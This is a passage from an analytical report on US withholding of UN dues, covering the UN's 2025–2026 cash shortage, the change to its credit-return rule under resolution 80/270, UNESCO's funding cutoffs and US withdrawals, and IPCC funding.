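Defenders of withholding argue that ordinary protest had failed. The Heritage Foundation noted that the United States had opposed large salary increases in 1974 and lost. It said that since 1979 the budget had passed even though the states that paid about 80% of it had abstained or voted against it. Schaefer argues more generally that an organization funded by assessments has little reason to listen to its members, since it bills them whatever they think of its work. In his view, only the fear that a large payer might not pay keeps spending down. He adds that the United States was fairly up to date with its peacekeeping payments under President Obama but did not gain noticeably more influence as a result.

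Defenders of withholding also deny that the duty to pay is absolute. The Heritage Foundation cited the Assembly's retreat in 1965, the American reservation of that year, and American court rulings that Congress may override a treaty. Those rulings settle only what American law allows. The argument from 1965 is stronger, but the American delegation weakened it by strongly supporting resolution 41/213, which reaffirmed that all members must meet their financial obligations "promptly and in full".

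The paper added that the UN's potential deficit would vanish if the Soviet Union paid its arrears. This argument, made in September 1986, became harder to sustain as the US share of the unpaid regular budget rose from 35% at the end of 1985 to 72% two years later.

### Which reforms the money bought

The 22% ceiling is the clearest success of US withholding. The Assembly refused to lower the American share in 1997, when the United States had promised money but not authorized it, and agreed after Congress had passed a law authorizing it. The change saved the United States about $38 million a year on the budget of the late 1990s and would save about $104 million on the 2026 budget. But it moved part of the American bill to other countries without making the UN more efficient. In 1985, the United States had rejected a Swedish proposal for a much lower ceiling.

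Withholding also helped to produce consensus budgeting. It contributed to the UN's cash shortage of 1987. GAO, which had no stake in defending the UN, concluded that the shortage had "helped to stimulate" the new budget procedures and some cost reductions. Other large contributors, including some American allies, also wanted tighter budgets. The same resolution set a target of cutting posts by 15% in three years, and in 1988 the Secretary-General planned a cut of 12.1% by the end of 1989.

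A 1994 US law withheld 10% of one year's contribution and 20% of the next until the UN created an independent inspector general's office. The General Assembly created one, the Office of Internal Oversight Services, that July. Congress had added a deadline and a financial penalty to an existing proposal. GAO had recommended such an office in 1992, and so had Dick Thornburgh, an American who was leaving his post as the UN's head of management, in 1993.

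Withholding money had less to do with many of the other reforms that Helms–Biden required. Bite and colleagues found that the UN and the three agencies already had inspectors general and clearer budgets, or were working on them, when Congress made these a condition of payment. Secretary-General Kofi Annan had already planned many of the remaining reforms. He had drawn on American proposals and knew what Congress wanted, so pressure may have led him to act sooner. But the United States would have got some of these reforms without withholding money.

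The cuts aimed at particular programmes achieved almost nothing. After eighteen years of deductions, the 1998 bill still called for the UN to abolish its Palestinian programmes.

The US could also win concessions unrelated to UN management by threatening to withhold money. In January 1994 the Senate voted unanimously to withhold $129 million if the UN continued to accredit ILGA, an international federation of gay and lesbian groups. The UN's members then withdrew the accreditation.

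### What it cost

Critics reply that the United States got less than it asked for and damaged its own cause. Bite reported a fear that the country had given reform "a bad name" in the 1980s by demanding changes and then not paying when they were made. In November 1996 the United States lost its seat on the UN's main budget advisory committee, and it then had to make regaining the seat a condition of paying its debts under Helms–Biden. Richard Sklar, the American ambassador for UN reform, told the Senate a year after the loss that close allies deeply resented the American position.

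Sweden's foreign minister, Lena Hjelm-Wallén, told the Assembly in 1999 that members could not set conditions for meeting their Charter obligations. Robert Fowler, Canada's ambassador, said American taxpayers owed the money to taxpayers in other countries, including some of the world's poorest. Allies can be expected to dislike paying more, so their anger alone does not show that the policy failed. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright's account is stronger evidence because her own government wanted the reforms. That September, she said the debt had made it especially hard to find allies for the changes Congress was demanding.

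On balance, withholding produced reform, though less than its defenders claim. It worked best when the United States asked for something specific that the Assembly could grant by an ordinary resolution, and when other governments believed that the money would follow. The 22% ceiling met both conditions. In 1986 the members granted the US request but the payment did not follow, which is why a European diplomat responded to the 1999 offer by saying "The check is in the mail".

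Congress waived its cap on US peacekeeping contributions from time to time while the US assessment rate was falling, but stopped in 2017, and the United States built up about $900 million in new arrears by early 2022. Schaefer still favours using the debt as leverage, but concedes that the United States had "little to show" for it, which he blames on a disengaged Congress and haphazard negotiating by the first Trump administration.

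## The UN cash shortage of 2025 and 2026

In the disputes of the 1980s and 1990s, the United States withheld part of its contribution and paid most of the rest, usually late. From January 2025 it withheld nearly all it owed to the UN's regular budget. The General Assembly had approved that budget, but approval only permits the Secretariat, the UN's permanent staff, to spend money. The Secretariat has to pay salaries from the cash members have sent, and its main reserve, the Working Capital Fund, covers less than a month of spending.

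### How the money ran out in 2025

The UN began 2025 with $114 million in cash for its regular budget, including any borrowing from its own reserves, according to a UN chart (2025). That was enough for about eleven days. Members owed $760 million from 2024, and most of that was still unpaid in December 2025, according to Global Issues' *UN chief warns unpaid dues near $1.6 billion, as budget cuts deepen* (2025).

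ISHR's *Governments approve major financial reform to alleviate UN cash crisis* estimates that 21% of members pay their dues within the 30 days allowed, another 23% by the end of June and another 22% by the end of September. Another 32% often or always fail to pay by the end of the year.

Two of the UN's 193 members, the United States and China, together owe 42% of its regular budget. If the other 191 paid in full on 1 January and these two paid nothing, the money would last until about the end of July.

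By 30 September 2025, members owed the regular budget $1.87 billion, including $1.5 billion from the United States. The United Nations reported that the Secretariat had already borrowed the whole Working Capital Fund and expected to start on its second reserve in October. After that, it would have only the spare cash of the closed war crimes tribunals. It had used the same three sources in the same order the year before.

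China paid on 29 October. By 1 December, 145 of the 193 members had paid in full, but $1.586 billion was still unpaid, $877 million of it for 2025. Neither the United States nor Russia had paid what it owed.

The Secretariat has to cut spending before its cash runs out, because most of its money goes to staff and other commitments that it cannot cancel quickly. It leaves posts vacant and postpones travel, meetings and purchases while it waits to see which member states pay. UN officials call this cash conservation, and 2022 was the only recent year they did not need it.

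Late payment and non-payment both lead to this freeze, but the damage differs. China does pay, though often after the months in which the UN needed the money, while the United States may not pay at all.

ISHR says some states use late payment, among other methods, to deprive the UN's human rights work of money. It reports that China and Russia have pressed the Assembly's budget committee to cut human rights posts and investigations. This lobbying does not explain why China pays late. China has also paid earlier each year since 2024, which does not fit a plan to cause a shortage. Russia attributes its late payments to sanctions that obstruct its bank transfers.

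### Crediting back money that never arrived

Under the UN's rules until 2026, a cash shortage in one year led to another the next. If the UN spent less than its budget, it had to reduce members' later bills by the difference. This made sense when the UN had collected money it did not need, but the rule also applied when the UN had underspent because members had not paid.

Suppose the budget is 100 every year. One member owes 20 and never pays, and the others owe 80 and pay on time. In the first year the UN collects 80 and spends 80. The 20 it did not spend counts on paper as a surplus, which it must credit to all members according to their shares. The paying members get 16, so their next bills come to 64 instead of 80. The other 4 goes to the member that did not pay, as a deduction from its debt.

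| Year | Bills to the paying members | Cash received and spent | Budget left unspent | Credit to the paying members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 20 | 16 |
| 2 | 64 | 64 | 36 | 28.8 |
| 3 | 51.2 | 51.2 | 48.8 | 39 |

If a member that owes a fifth of the UN's dues stopped paying, the UN's cash would shrink by a fifth each year. The actual decline was slower because credits took about a year longer to appear on members' bills and the United States made occasional payments.

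The sums were still large. The UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, gave the amounts that the UN would have had to credit under the old rule, as reported in Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026):

- about $225 million for peacekeeping in July 2026
- $420 million for the regular budget in January 2027, about 12% of a year's budget
- $900 million for peacekeeping in July 2027

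The UN had met the same problem in 1987, when the Assembly suspended the rule for one budget and then let it return.

### What resolution 80/270 changed

On 30 June 2026 the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/270 without a vote. The UN General Assembly's *Credit-return methodology* (2026) still requires the UN to return unspent money that it holds in cash, income above the forecast, and money set aside in earlier years for commitments it later cancelled. But the UN no longer credits members with money it has not received because a member did not pay. It records those sums in separate accounts and pays them out only when the overdue contributions come in, according to PassBlue's *‘We’ve Prevented a Crash,’ Says UN Controller About the Organization’s Cash Woes* (2026).

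In the example, the UN would now credit nothing and have 80 to spend every year. In reality, Ramanathan told the budget committee that he expected to return about $320 million over the following twelve months instead of $1.5 billion, according to the UN's account of the meeting.

The members that pay bear the cost of this change. Under the old rule, they eventually paid only their own share of what the UN had spent, which in the example is 64 of the 80. Now they pay all 80, so they also cover the share of the member that withholds. They accepted this because the UN would otherwise have shrunk every year.

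The resolution does much less about late payment. If a large member pays on 27 December, the money arrives too late for the UN to spend that year, so it counts as unspent and the UN must still return it. Otherwise, the UN could use the money to pay salaries the next spring while it waits for the same member to pay again.

The new method is a four-year trial. It begins with the credits that would have reduced the peacekeeping bills of July 2026, and it also covers the regular budget and the tribunals. The Assembly is to decide during its 83rd session, which opens in September 2028, whether to continue the method.

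Nobody involved presented the measure as a cure. Ramanathan compared the UN to a leaking boat that could now reach the shore for repairs. The resolution notes that saving cash is not "a sustainable solution" and that only full and timely payment would be. According to a transcript of the UN's *Fifth Committee, 33rd plenary meeting*, Russia's delegate correctly noted that the Assembly had already enlarged the Working Capital Fund and let peacekeeping missions pool their cash, and the shortage had still grown worse. Russia had itself been behind on its dues the previous December.

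### What the United States owed and paid in 2026

In late January 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres warned members that cash for the regular budget could run out by July. In February, the United States paid $160 million towards its regular budget debt of $2.196 billion, the Associated Press reported. That left $2.036 billion unpaid, which matches the Congressional Research Service's figure for the end of April.

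By 1 July the UN had collected 56% of the year's contributions. China still owed $428 million. Ramanathan said the money would be gone by September. He said he would pay for that month's meeting of world leaders by "scrounging around and stopping other payments", as quoted in The Hitavada's *‘UN risks going broke by Aug end’* (2026).

In a letter dated 4 August, the US State Department told Congress that it would pay $725 million toward the UN's regular budget (The Jerusalem Post, *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt*). It also planned to pay $125 million for peacekeeping in Haiti and the Democratic Republic of Congo (AP, *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes*, 2026). In September, the United States paid the full $725 million, plus $102 million for peacekeeping (The New Indian Express, *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026*, 2026).

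The September figures in the table come from Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026), which takes them from the Congressional Research Service.

| Date in 2026 | Owed to the regular budget | Owed for peacekeeping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April | $2.037 billion | $2.247 billion | $4.28 billion |
| 30 September | $1.31 billion | $2.95 billion | $4.26 billion |

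The $725 million payment accounts for the whole fall in the regular budget debt, from $2.037 billion to $1.312 billion. The peacekeeping debt rose by about $700 million over the same five months, even though the United States had paid $102 million toward it. The UN must therefore have sent about $800 million in new peacekeeping bills, which is plausible because its peacekeeping year begins in July. The United States paid $827 million in September, but its total debt was only about $24 million lower than in April.

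2026 was a better year for the UN's regular budget than the warnings had suggested. The United States paid $885 million, which covered its $767 million bill for the year and about $118 million of old debt. But most of the money came in September, after the UN had frozen spending for the first eight months of the year.

Washington says it owes much less than the UN claims. It has openly refused to pay about $153 million on policy grounds, including $10.6 million for the Human Rights Council and money for UNRWA, the agency for Palestinian refugees. Even if the UN gave up its claim to that money, it would still be claiming over $4 billion.

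The September payments may not be enough for the United States to keep its vote in the General Assembly. Its debt on 30 September was about $140 million below the two-year limit under Article 19, and more peacekeeping bills were due before January. Eugene Chen, a former UN official who had forecast the problem in 2025, said in August that the United States would probably lose its vote unless it paid more than the $725 million.

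### A smaller budget and less work

The 2026 regular budget of $3.45 billion is $270 million below the 2025 budget, according to IISD's *UN’s USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*. That is a cut of 7%. The figure of 15%, which the Congressional Research Service attaches to the adopted budget, is the cut Guterres proposed in October 2025. He asked for $3.238 billion, as Mishra (2025), in *UN Faces ‘Race to Bankruptcy’ as Guterres Unveils Sharply Reduced 2026 Budget*, reported, and the Assembly approved about $210 million more. (Even the proposal was only 13% below the full 2025 budget, so the 15% probably leaves some items out.)

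The staff cuts were deeper. The Secretariat abolished about 2,900 posts on 1 January 2026, and by October the total had reached 3,116. Many were already vacant or became vacant through voluntary departures and transfers, but the Congressional Research Service reports more than 1,000 staff separations.

ISHR has compiled the effects on human rights work:

- Independent experts halved their visits to countries.
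- The committees that review how states keep human rights treaties cut their sessions by nearly a third.
- Inquiries into atrocities, including those on Ukraine, Venezuela and Palestine, lost half their capacity to monitor and report.
- An inquiry into crimes in eastern Congo could not start full operations, because the Secretariat had frozen hiring.

ISHR has an interest in stressing these losses, but more than forty countries also complained in a joint statement in December 2025 that the cuts fell disproportionately on human rights.

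Peacekeeping shrank faster than the regular budget. In October 2025 the United States agreed to pay $682 million of its $1.4 billion peacekeeping bill for the year, and UN officials said they would have to cut a quarter of troops and personnel worldwide, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Agrees to Pay Some But Not All* (2025). In June 2026 the Assembly approved a peacekeeping budget of $5.1 billion, 10% less than the year before. Ramanathan said that if the old credit rule had also applied, some missions would have had to run on 60–65% of their original budgets.

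### UN80 and the American conditions

Many of these cuts came through UN80, a reform programme that Guterres launched in March 2025, the UN's eightieth year. The Secretariat is using the programme to look for savings, review the nearly 4,000 decisions that give UN bodies their tasks, and consider merging some of those bodies. One proposal would merge UN Women with the UN Population Fund, and another would merge the UN Development Programme with the UN Office for Project Services. By October 2026 the Secretariat had merged its payroll operations and moved some work to cheaper cities.

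The UN says UN80 is meant to make the organization more cost-effective and is not a direct response to the cash shortage. Members disagree about its purpose. The Trump administration has treated it as a chance to cut programmes and staff and return the UN's focus to peace and security. China and a group of developing countries say reform should put development first and not simply cut the budget.

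In April 2026, the United States reportedly made payment conditional on pension changes and cuts in senior posts. American officials have also asked for lower staff pay and benefits, fewer peacekeeping missions, more narrowly focused political missions and stronger internal oversight.

The Secretary-General cannot deliver all of this himself because many of the reforms would need the General Assembly's approval. In October, a month after the American payment, Guterres proposed abolishing some high-level posts and downgrading 14 others. The State Department did not answer Reuters' questions about why it was paying, so it is unclear whether the United States was rewarding progress, protecting its vote or preparing for President Trump's September speech to the Assembly.

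### Whether spending cuts can cure a payment problem

The argument that an organization should spend less when it cannot pay its bills mostly fails for the UN, because the UN's income depends on its budget. When the Assembly cuts the budget, it also cuts the bills it sends to the members that pay.

If the United States pays nothing, the $270 million budget cut improves the UN's cash position by only $59 million. The UN spends $270 million less, but the other members, who owe 78% of the budget, also send about $211 million less. The missing American share, about $760 million, is still 22% of the budget, as it would be at any budget size. The smaller budget makes the Working Capital Fund last only about two days longer.

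The 2026 figures fit this arithmetic. Members' debt to the regular budget fell from $1.87 billion in autumn 2025 to $1.46 billion a year later. Without the $725 million from Washington, it would have been nearly $2.2 billion, more than before the cuts. In *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026), the financial controller Jose Navarro argues that hiring freezes and emergency borrowing are signs of insolvency, not reform. He adds that nobody can judge an organization's efficiency when its spending depends on whether the money arrives.

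Navarro also cites an American claim that the 2026 budget saves the United States $570 million in assessments. That cannot be right if the comparison is with the 2025 budget, because the US share of the $270 million cut, at 22%, is about $59 million.

Cuts could still work indirectly by persuading the United States to pay, and Schaefer thinks they have. In his April testimony, he described the $160 million payment and $684 million for peacekeeping as rewards that encourage cooperation. But he linked the peacekeeping money to the renewal of missions and to UN support for a security force in Haiti, which are political concessions rather than savings. If Washington pays for such concessions, a smaller budget may not bring in much more money. Schaefer also warns that the United States will lose its influence if it doesn't pay when the UN makes the changes Washington wants.

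One kind of restraint that does help is for the Assembly to leave the budget and members' bills unchanged while the Secretariat plans to spend only what it expects to collect. Resolution 80/270 made this workable. Under the old rule, the UN would have had to credit the difference back to members, but now it can keep spending at the lower level for as long as the trial lasts. This is politically difficult because the Assembly would be approving programmes that everyone knows the UN will not fully carry out, and the Secretariat would be choosing which ones to drop. Chen told PassBlue that the UN should accept that the United States now practises "a la carte financing" and work around it without rewarding members that don't pay.

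On 13 October 2026 Guterres proposed a 2027 budget of $3.3 billion, which he called a cut of $40.8 million, or 1.2%, according to Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026). He was evidently comparing it with a narrower 2026 figure than $3.45 billion. He told the budget committee that "efficiency alone cannot compensate for an unstable financial foundation". He leaves office on 31 December. His successor will begin 2027 with over 3,000 fewer posts, and the UN will still depend on when two governments decide to pay.

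## UNESCO: an automatic cutoff in 2011 and three US withdrawals

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, has received no American money for most of the past four decades. The United States left at the end of 1984 and rejoined in 2003. It stopped paying in 2011 because US law required it to. It left again in 2018, rejoined in 2023 and will leave for the third time on 31 December 2026.

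### The first exit

The Reagan administration gave notice on 28 December 1983 that the United States would leave UNESCO. Under UNESCO's constitution, a withdrawal takes effect on 31 December of the year after notice is given, so giving notice in late December kept the wait to just over a year.

*UNESCO Membership* (McHugh 2003) lists the administration's complaints, starting with the political ones. UNESCO's General Conference, in which every member has a vote, had condemned Israel in 1974, and critics thought the organization was putting collective rights above individual ones. The administration also saw a threat to the free press. Developing countries had complained that a few rich countries supplied most of the world's news and covered everyone else badly. A 1976 UNESCO draft would have made governments responsible for the international activities of media under their jurisdiction. The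 developing countries' campaign also led to proposals to license journalists, which UNESCO never adopted.

Money was also in dispute. In 1982 the members voted for real budget growth of 4% to 6%, although the countries that abstained or voted against it paid 85% of the assessed budget. A year later they passed a two-year budget of $374.4 million by 126 votes to 1, with only the United States voting against it. UNESCO's Director-General, Amadou-Mahtar M'Bow of Senegal, replied that the budget had fallen by 13% in constant dollars. The two sides were using different currencies and price bases, so each could find a figure that supported its position. Many observers thought M'Bow himself was a large part of the problem, though the American letter of withdrawal did not mention him.

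UNESCO lost about $47 million a year, a quarter of its budget. Britain and Singapore followed the United States out at the end of 1985. Singapore complained that its dues were too high. Britain acknowledged some progress but named nine areas that still needed reform.

UNESCO tried to keep the United States during the notice year. M'Bow gave an American subordinate the power to appoint staff up to a certain level and set up five working groups on management. The Executive Board, a smaller body of elected members, recommended a budget with no growth. The State Department judged this inadequate, and its monitoring panel found no substantial change. But the General Conference, which decides the programme and budget and had the power to meet the main American demands, meets only every other year. It had no session in 1984, so it could not have acted before the deadline.

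M'Bow left in 1987. His successor, Federico Mayor, set out to reform UNESCO's management, and by 1993 the GAO was satisfied that the organization was committed to reform. That June the State Department recommended rejoining. President Clinton wrote to Mayor in 1995 that UNESCO had made great progress but that the United States could not afford to return. The deepest cuts came after 1999, when a new Director-General, Koichiro Matsuura of Japan, abolished half the senior posts and reduced the staff by a quarter.

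President Bush announced the return in September 2002, in the speech in which he asked the UN for support over Iraq. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) list seeking that support as one of his motives, alongside the reforms, in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* The United States rejoined on 1 October 2003 with a 22% share of UNESCO's budget, and budgeted a one-time $5.5 million for the organization's reserve.

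The Heritage Foundation, an early and harsh critic of UNESCO, wrote in 2001 that after sixteen years of American absence the organization was much closer to American positions than it had been in 1984. Some of Matsuura's reforms were probably meant to win the United States back, since he said that UNESCO had to become universal again. But the quarrel over the press faded partly because the Cold War ended, and the United States stayed out for a decade after its own diplomats had recommended going back. The United States also struggled to replace UNESCO's work. The National Academy of Sciences found no single alternative to UNESCO in science, and American scientific organizations later criticized how little money the substitute programmes received.

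### Two laws and a vote

The 2011 cutoff traces back to April 1989, when the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) asked UNESCO to admit Palestine as a member state. Congress responded in 1990 with a law that bars funds to the UN or any specialized agency that gives the PLO "the same standing as member states". A second law, in 1994, bars contributions to any UN affiliate that grants full membership as a state to a group without "the internationally recognized attributes of statehood". Neither provision lets the President waive it.

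For 22 years UNESCO's members repeatedly put off the Palestinian application for membership. Then in 2011 the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, began a campaign for recognition across the UN. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Nations Educational, Scientific, and Cultural Organization (UNESCO)*, the Executive Board recommended admission on 5 October by 40 votes to 4, with 14 abstentions, and the General Conference approved it on 31 October by 107 to 14, with 52 abstentions. The second vote was well over the two-thirds majority needed.

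The Obama administration had voted against admission both times. It wanted to keep paying but could not, and the United States stopped its contributions immediately.

The timing made the loss worse because the United States pays late in the year and had paid nothing for 2011 by the end of October. By then UNESCO had spent ten months of that year's budget expecting about $79 million that did not come, and it ended the year $72 million short.

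### Running on less

UNESCO cut its planned spending for 2012 and 2013 from $653 million to $465 million, a reduction of 29%. The American share was only 22%, so the cut presumably also covered part of the shortfall left from 2011.

Irina Bokova, the Director-General at the time, opened an emergency fund to which governments, institutions and individuals could contribute. By late 2013 it had raised $75.1 million, which replaced about 40% of what she had cut. She reduced staff travel by 73% and spending on consultants by 70%. She also abolished more than 40 posts, and at the end of 2012 another 311 of the 1,854 posts in the regular budget were vacant.

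Like the UN Secretariat, UNESCO could not cut its staff costs quickly. Before the crisis, its education sector had a budget of $57.7 million a year. Nearly $32 million of that went to staff, which left about $25 million for education work.

In September 2013 Bokova told the Executive Board that UNESCO had "balanced the books", but that it could no longer carry out its full mission with the money it had and that emergency fundraising was not a long-term solution. Others pointed out that UNESCO had managed without the United States from 1984 to 2003. Both points can be true, because an organization can pay its bills for years while steadily doing less.

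The United States lost its vote in the General Conference in November 2013, under a UNESCO rule much like Article 19. It could no longer vote on the budget or the choice of Director-General. But it kept its seat and vote on the Executive Board, so it could still take part in the decisions that this smaller body makes between conferences.

Because the United States was still a member, UNESCO kept billing it for 22% of the budget. The US debt grew by roughly $80 million a year, and nothing prompted the other members to divide the missing share among themselves.

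### What an automatic trigger does

Congress had cut off UNESCO's funding before, but on terms that left room for a deal. After the resolutions against Israel in 1974, it barred payment until the President certified that UNESCO had returned to its proper objectives and taken concrete steps to correct its political actions. According to McHugh, the United States paid $3.5 million in 1976, the minimum it needed to keep its vote, and UNESCO let Israel join its European regional group the same year. Two resolutions condemning Israel remained in force, but President Ford decided that the concession was enough and issued the certification. Congress paid off the debt in stages by 1978.

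The laws of 1990 and 1994 do not allow for a judgement like Ford's. UNESCO could not offer Washington a better budget or a friendlier programme in exchange for the money, because only reversing Palestine's admission would have satisfied them. President Obama could not accept a compromise either. He asked Congress for a waiver and for nearly $80 million in dues for each of the fiscal years 2013 and 2014, and Congress refused the waiver both times.

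The trigger was also unrelated to UNESCO's work. Another American law, passed in the early 1980s, would have cut off US funding if UNESCO implemented any policy of licensing journalists. That law concerned UNESCO's own conduct, and UNESCO avoided the penalty by not adopting such a policy. The question of Palestinian statehood came from outside. UNESCO's staff, who would have to live with the cuts, had no vote on it, and the governments that voted were deciding about Palestine more than about literacy programmes or tsunami warnings.

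The argument for an automatic rule is that it makes a threat believable. A President who can waive a penalty will come under pressure to waive it, and other governments know this. Opponents of a waiver told Congress that it would give Palestine a "green light" to apply to other UN agencies. Some evidence supports this argument. UNESCO deferred Palestine's application for more than two decades while the laws were in force, and Palestine has remained an observer at the WHO, where the American contribution was far larger. Palestine joined UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, in 2018, but the United States had left UNIDO long before, so there was no American funding for the laws to cut.

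The laws may therefore have protected other agencies, but they failed to deter UNESCO in 2011. After that, they could only serve as punishment. They also harmed the United States, which lost its vote and some influence over programmes it valued, such as Holocaust education.

A few years later, Japan put pressure on UNESCO by withholding money, but it stayed free to resume paying when it chose. In October 2015 UNESCO added documents on the Nanjing massacre of 1937, submitted by China, to its Memory of the World register, a list of important archives. Japan objected to the documents and to a procedure that had given it no say. In 2016 it withheld its dues of about 3.85 billion yen, or roughly $35 million, until December. Japan was then the largest contributor still funding UNESCO, since the United States was paying nothing.

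Japan did not get the documents removed. But in 2017 UNESCO postponed a decision on records of the women whom the Japanese army had forced into brothels, and in 2021 it changed the register's rules so that governments can contest a nomination. The money was surely not the only reason, since other members also thought the procedure needed reform. Still, Japan had found a demand that UNESCO could meet, and Japan could release the money whenever it chose. UNESCO faced some months of uncertainty but lost no income, because Japan paid before the end of the year.

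### Out, in and out again

The Trump administration gave notice of the second American exit in October 2017. *The United States Withdraws From UNESCO* (Nauert, 2017), a State Department statement, cited "mounting arrears", the need for fundamental reform and anti-Israel bias. That July UNESCO had listed the old town of Hebron as a Palestinian World Heritage site, which the American ambassador to the UN called an "affront to history".

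The first reason, the arrears, is odd because American law had created them. By then they exceeded $550 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO)*. Leaving still made financial sense, since it was the only way to stop the arrears from growing without changing the law. The exit did UNESCO little further financial harm because it had received no American dues for six years.

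The table sets out the departures since 1983.

| Member | Gave notice | Left | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | December 1983 | End of 1984 | 2003 |
| Britain | December 1984 | End of 1985 | 1997 |
| Singapore | December 1984 | End of 1985 | 2007 |
| United States | October 2017 | End of 2018 | 2023 |
| Israel | December 2017 | End of 2018 | No |
| Nicaragua | May 2025 | End of 2026 | |
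| United States | July 2025 | End of 2026 | |

The Biden administration wanted to rejoin UNESCO, mainly because of China's growing influence there, PBS reported. It first needed the waiver that Obama never got. Congress included one in a large spending bill at the end of 2022, according to The Jerusalem Post, eleven years after the cutoff. Congress had changed its mind about whether the penalty was worth keeping, even though Palestine, whose admission had triggered it, was still a member.

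The debt now stood at $612 million, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Questions Biden Administration’s Decision to Rejoin UNESCO*. That is about eight years of dues, for 2011 to 2018, so the debt had stopped growing when the United States left. The administration planned to repay it over several years and asked Congress for $150 million for 2024. About $75 million of that would cover the year's dues, leaving about $75 million for the debt. At that pace, repayment would have taken about eight years.

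UNESCO's best means of collecting the unpaid dues was that the United States wanted to return, and even then the amount was negotiable. Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the committee, objected to the whole plan. He said that the State Department and UNESCO had both given assurances the year before that the United States would not have to pay the full amount.

The United States announced its third withdrawal from UNESCO on 22 July 2025, two years after rejoining. In *The United States Withdraws From The United Nations Educational, Scientific And Cultural*, State Department spokesperson Bruce (2025) complained of "divisive social and cultural causes" and of UNESCO's attention to the UN's development goals. She also cited the 2011 admission of Palestine, which she called "highly problematic", even though Congress had waived the financial penalty for that vote.

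### A smaller share of a larger budget

UNESCO was better prepared this time. Audrey Azoulay, then its Director-General, said she had expected the decision and that American money now made up 8% of the budget, UN News' *UN laments US withdrawal from its educational and cultural agency* (2025) reported. In her statement, reproduced in ifeng's *关于美国退出联合国教科文组织的声明*, she compared this with 40% at some other UN bodies. She also said that voluntary contributions had doubled since 2018 and that UNESCO was not considering layoffs.

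The 8% is a share of all UNESCO's money, including voluntary contributions, whereas the 22% that UNESCO lost in 2011 was a share of its regular budget. The American share of the regular budget was still 22% in 2025.

The dollar amount had barely changed either. The United States paid $78.8 million in assessed contributions in fiscal year 2011, and Smithsonian Magazine put its expected contribution for 2025 at $75 million. UNESCO became less dependent on the United States by raising more money from other contributors. If $75 million was 8% of the total, UNESCO had about $940 million a year from all sources, including about $600 million from outside assessments. Before the voluntary money doubled, the same contribution would have been roughly 12% of the total.

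This protects some of UNESCO's work much better than the rest. Donors usually earmark voluntary money for projects they choose, but those projects need offices and permanent staff that the regular budget pays for. When Japan funded literacy classes for Afghan soldiers, for example, UNESCO ran them through a field office and an education bureau that depended on assessed contributions. Several governments raised the problem at the Executive Board in October 2025. Saint Lucia wanted the next Director-General to give absolute priority to voluntary money without conditions, and Albania said UNESCO still needed a predictable budget based on assessments, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO Executive Board* (2025).

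The remaining members did not agree to pay the US share. In November 2025 the General Conference set assessments of $342.7 million for 2026 and $267.3 million for 2027, a drop of 22%. The reduction matches what the United States and Nicaragua would have owed in 2027. The United States would have owed nearly all of it. These figures come from *Revised Programme and Budget 2026–2027 (43 C/5 Rev.)* (2026) of the Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission, the UNESCO body that coordinates ocean research and tsunami warnings.

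The two countries still owed their dues for 2026, their notice year. The Conference asked for a second spending plan of $534.6 million, besides the two-year budget of $610 million, in case neither paid. The difference, $75.4 million, is one year of their contributions. UNESCO had no such plan in 2011, when it found out about the cutoff with two months of the year left. It was slow to produce one this time too, and in October 2025 Türkiye, Botswana and Saint Lucia criticized the Secretariat for coming to the Board without one.

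Under the smaller plan, the ocean commission's regular budget would fall 23%, from $21.1 million in 2024–2025 to $16.3 million, according to its own accounts. Staff costs would rise slightly, from $12.1 million to $12.3 million. All other spending would fall from $9.0 million to $3.9 million, and non-staff money for early warning and related services would fall by more than half. The commission had kept all 34.5 of its posts in the plan, though it had frozen recruitment until the Board approved the budget in April 2026. It hoped to raise another $22 million in voluntary contributions, more than its regular budget.

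The Conference also found a one-off $31 million to soften the cuts. It took $23 million from the balance of an account for management costs and $8 million from the advances that the two departing members had paid into UNESCO's Working Capital Fund. The ocean commission got $500,000 of this, about a tenth of what it would lose under the smaller plan.

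## The IPCC and the UN climate secretariat without US money

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, is funded by voluntary contributions. The secretariat of the UN climate convention, which organizes the yearly climate summits, charges dues. The United States paid neither in 2025, and in January 2026 it announced that it was leaving both.

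### A trust fund filled by gifts

Governments created the IPCC in 1988. It does no research of its own. Volunteer scientists review published studies and write long reports, and member governments approve the results by consensus. Three working groups cover the physical science, the effects of climate change, and ways to cut emissions. (People who design scientific panels on other subjects, including the UN's panel on AI, often look to it as a model.)

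IPCC authors are unpaid, and richer countries normally cover their own scientists' travel, so the IPCC Trust Fund mainly pays for people from developing countries to attend meetings. Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch* puts the panel's operating budget at about $9 million a year, slightly less than one day of the UN's regular budget.

The United States has given the IPCC about $67 million over the panel's history, or 30% of all voluntary contributions, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the American exit. That averages less than $2 million a year, but the total is more than four times that of the European Union, the next-largest direct contributor. The first Trump administration cut off the money in 2017. Other countries gave more in response, and the United States later resumed paying. The panel finished its sixth round of reports, which informed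 a 2023 UN review of climate action.

Other donors have not filled the gap this time. In 2025 the United States gave nothing, and the fund received CHF 3.8 million in total and spent CHF 6.9 million, according to a fundraising paper by the IPCC secretariat (2026). The American halt explains only part of the shortfall, since spending had already exceeded contributions in 2024.

The IPCC covered the difference from its savings. Its cash fell from CHF 17.8 million to CHF 14.7 million during 2025, still enough for about two years of spending at that year's rate. It could save this much because, unlike the UN, it can carry unspent money forward.

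### The order to leave 66 bodies

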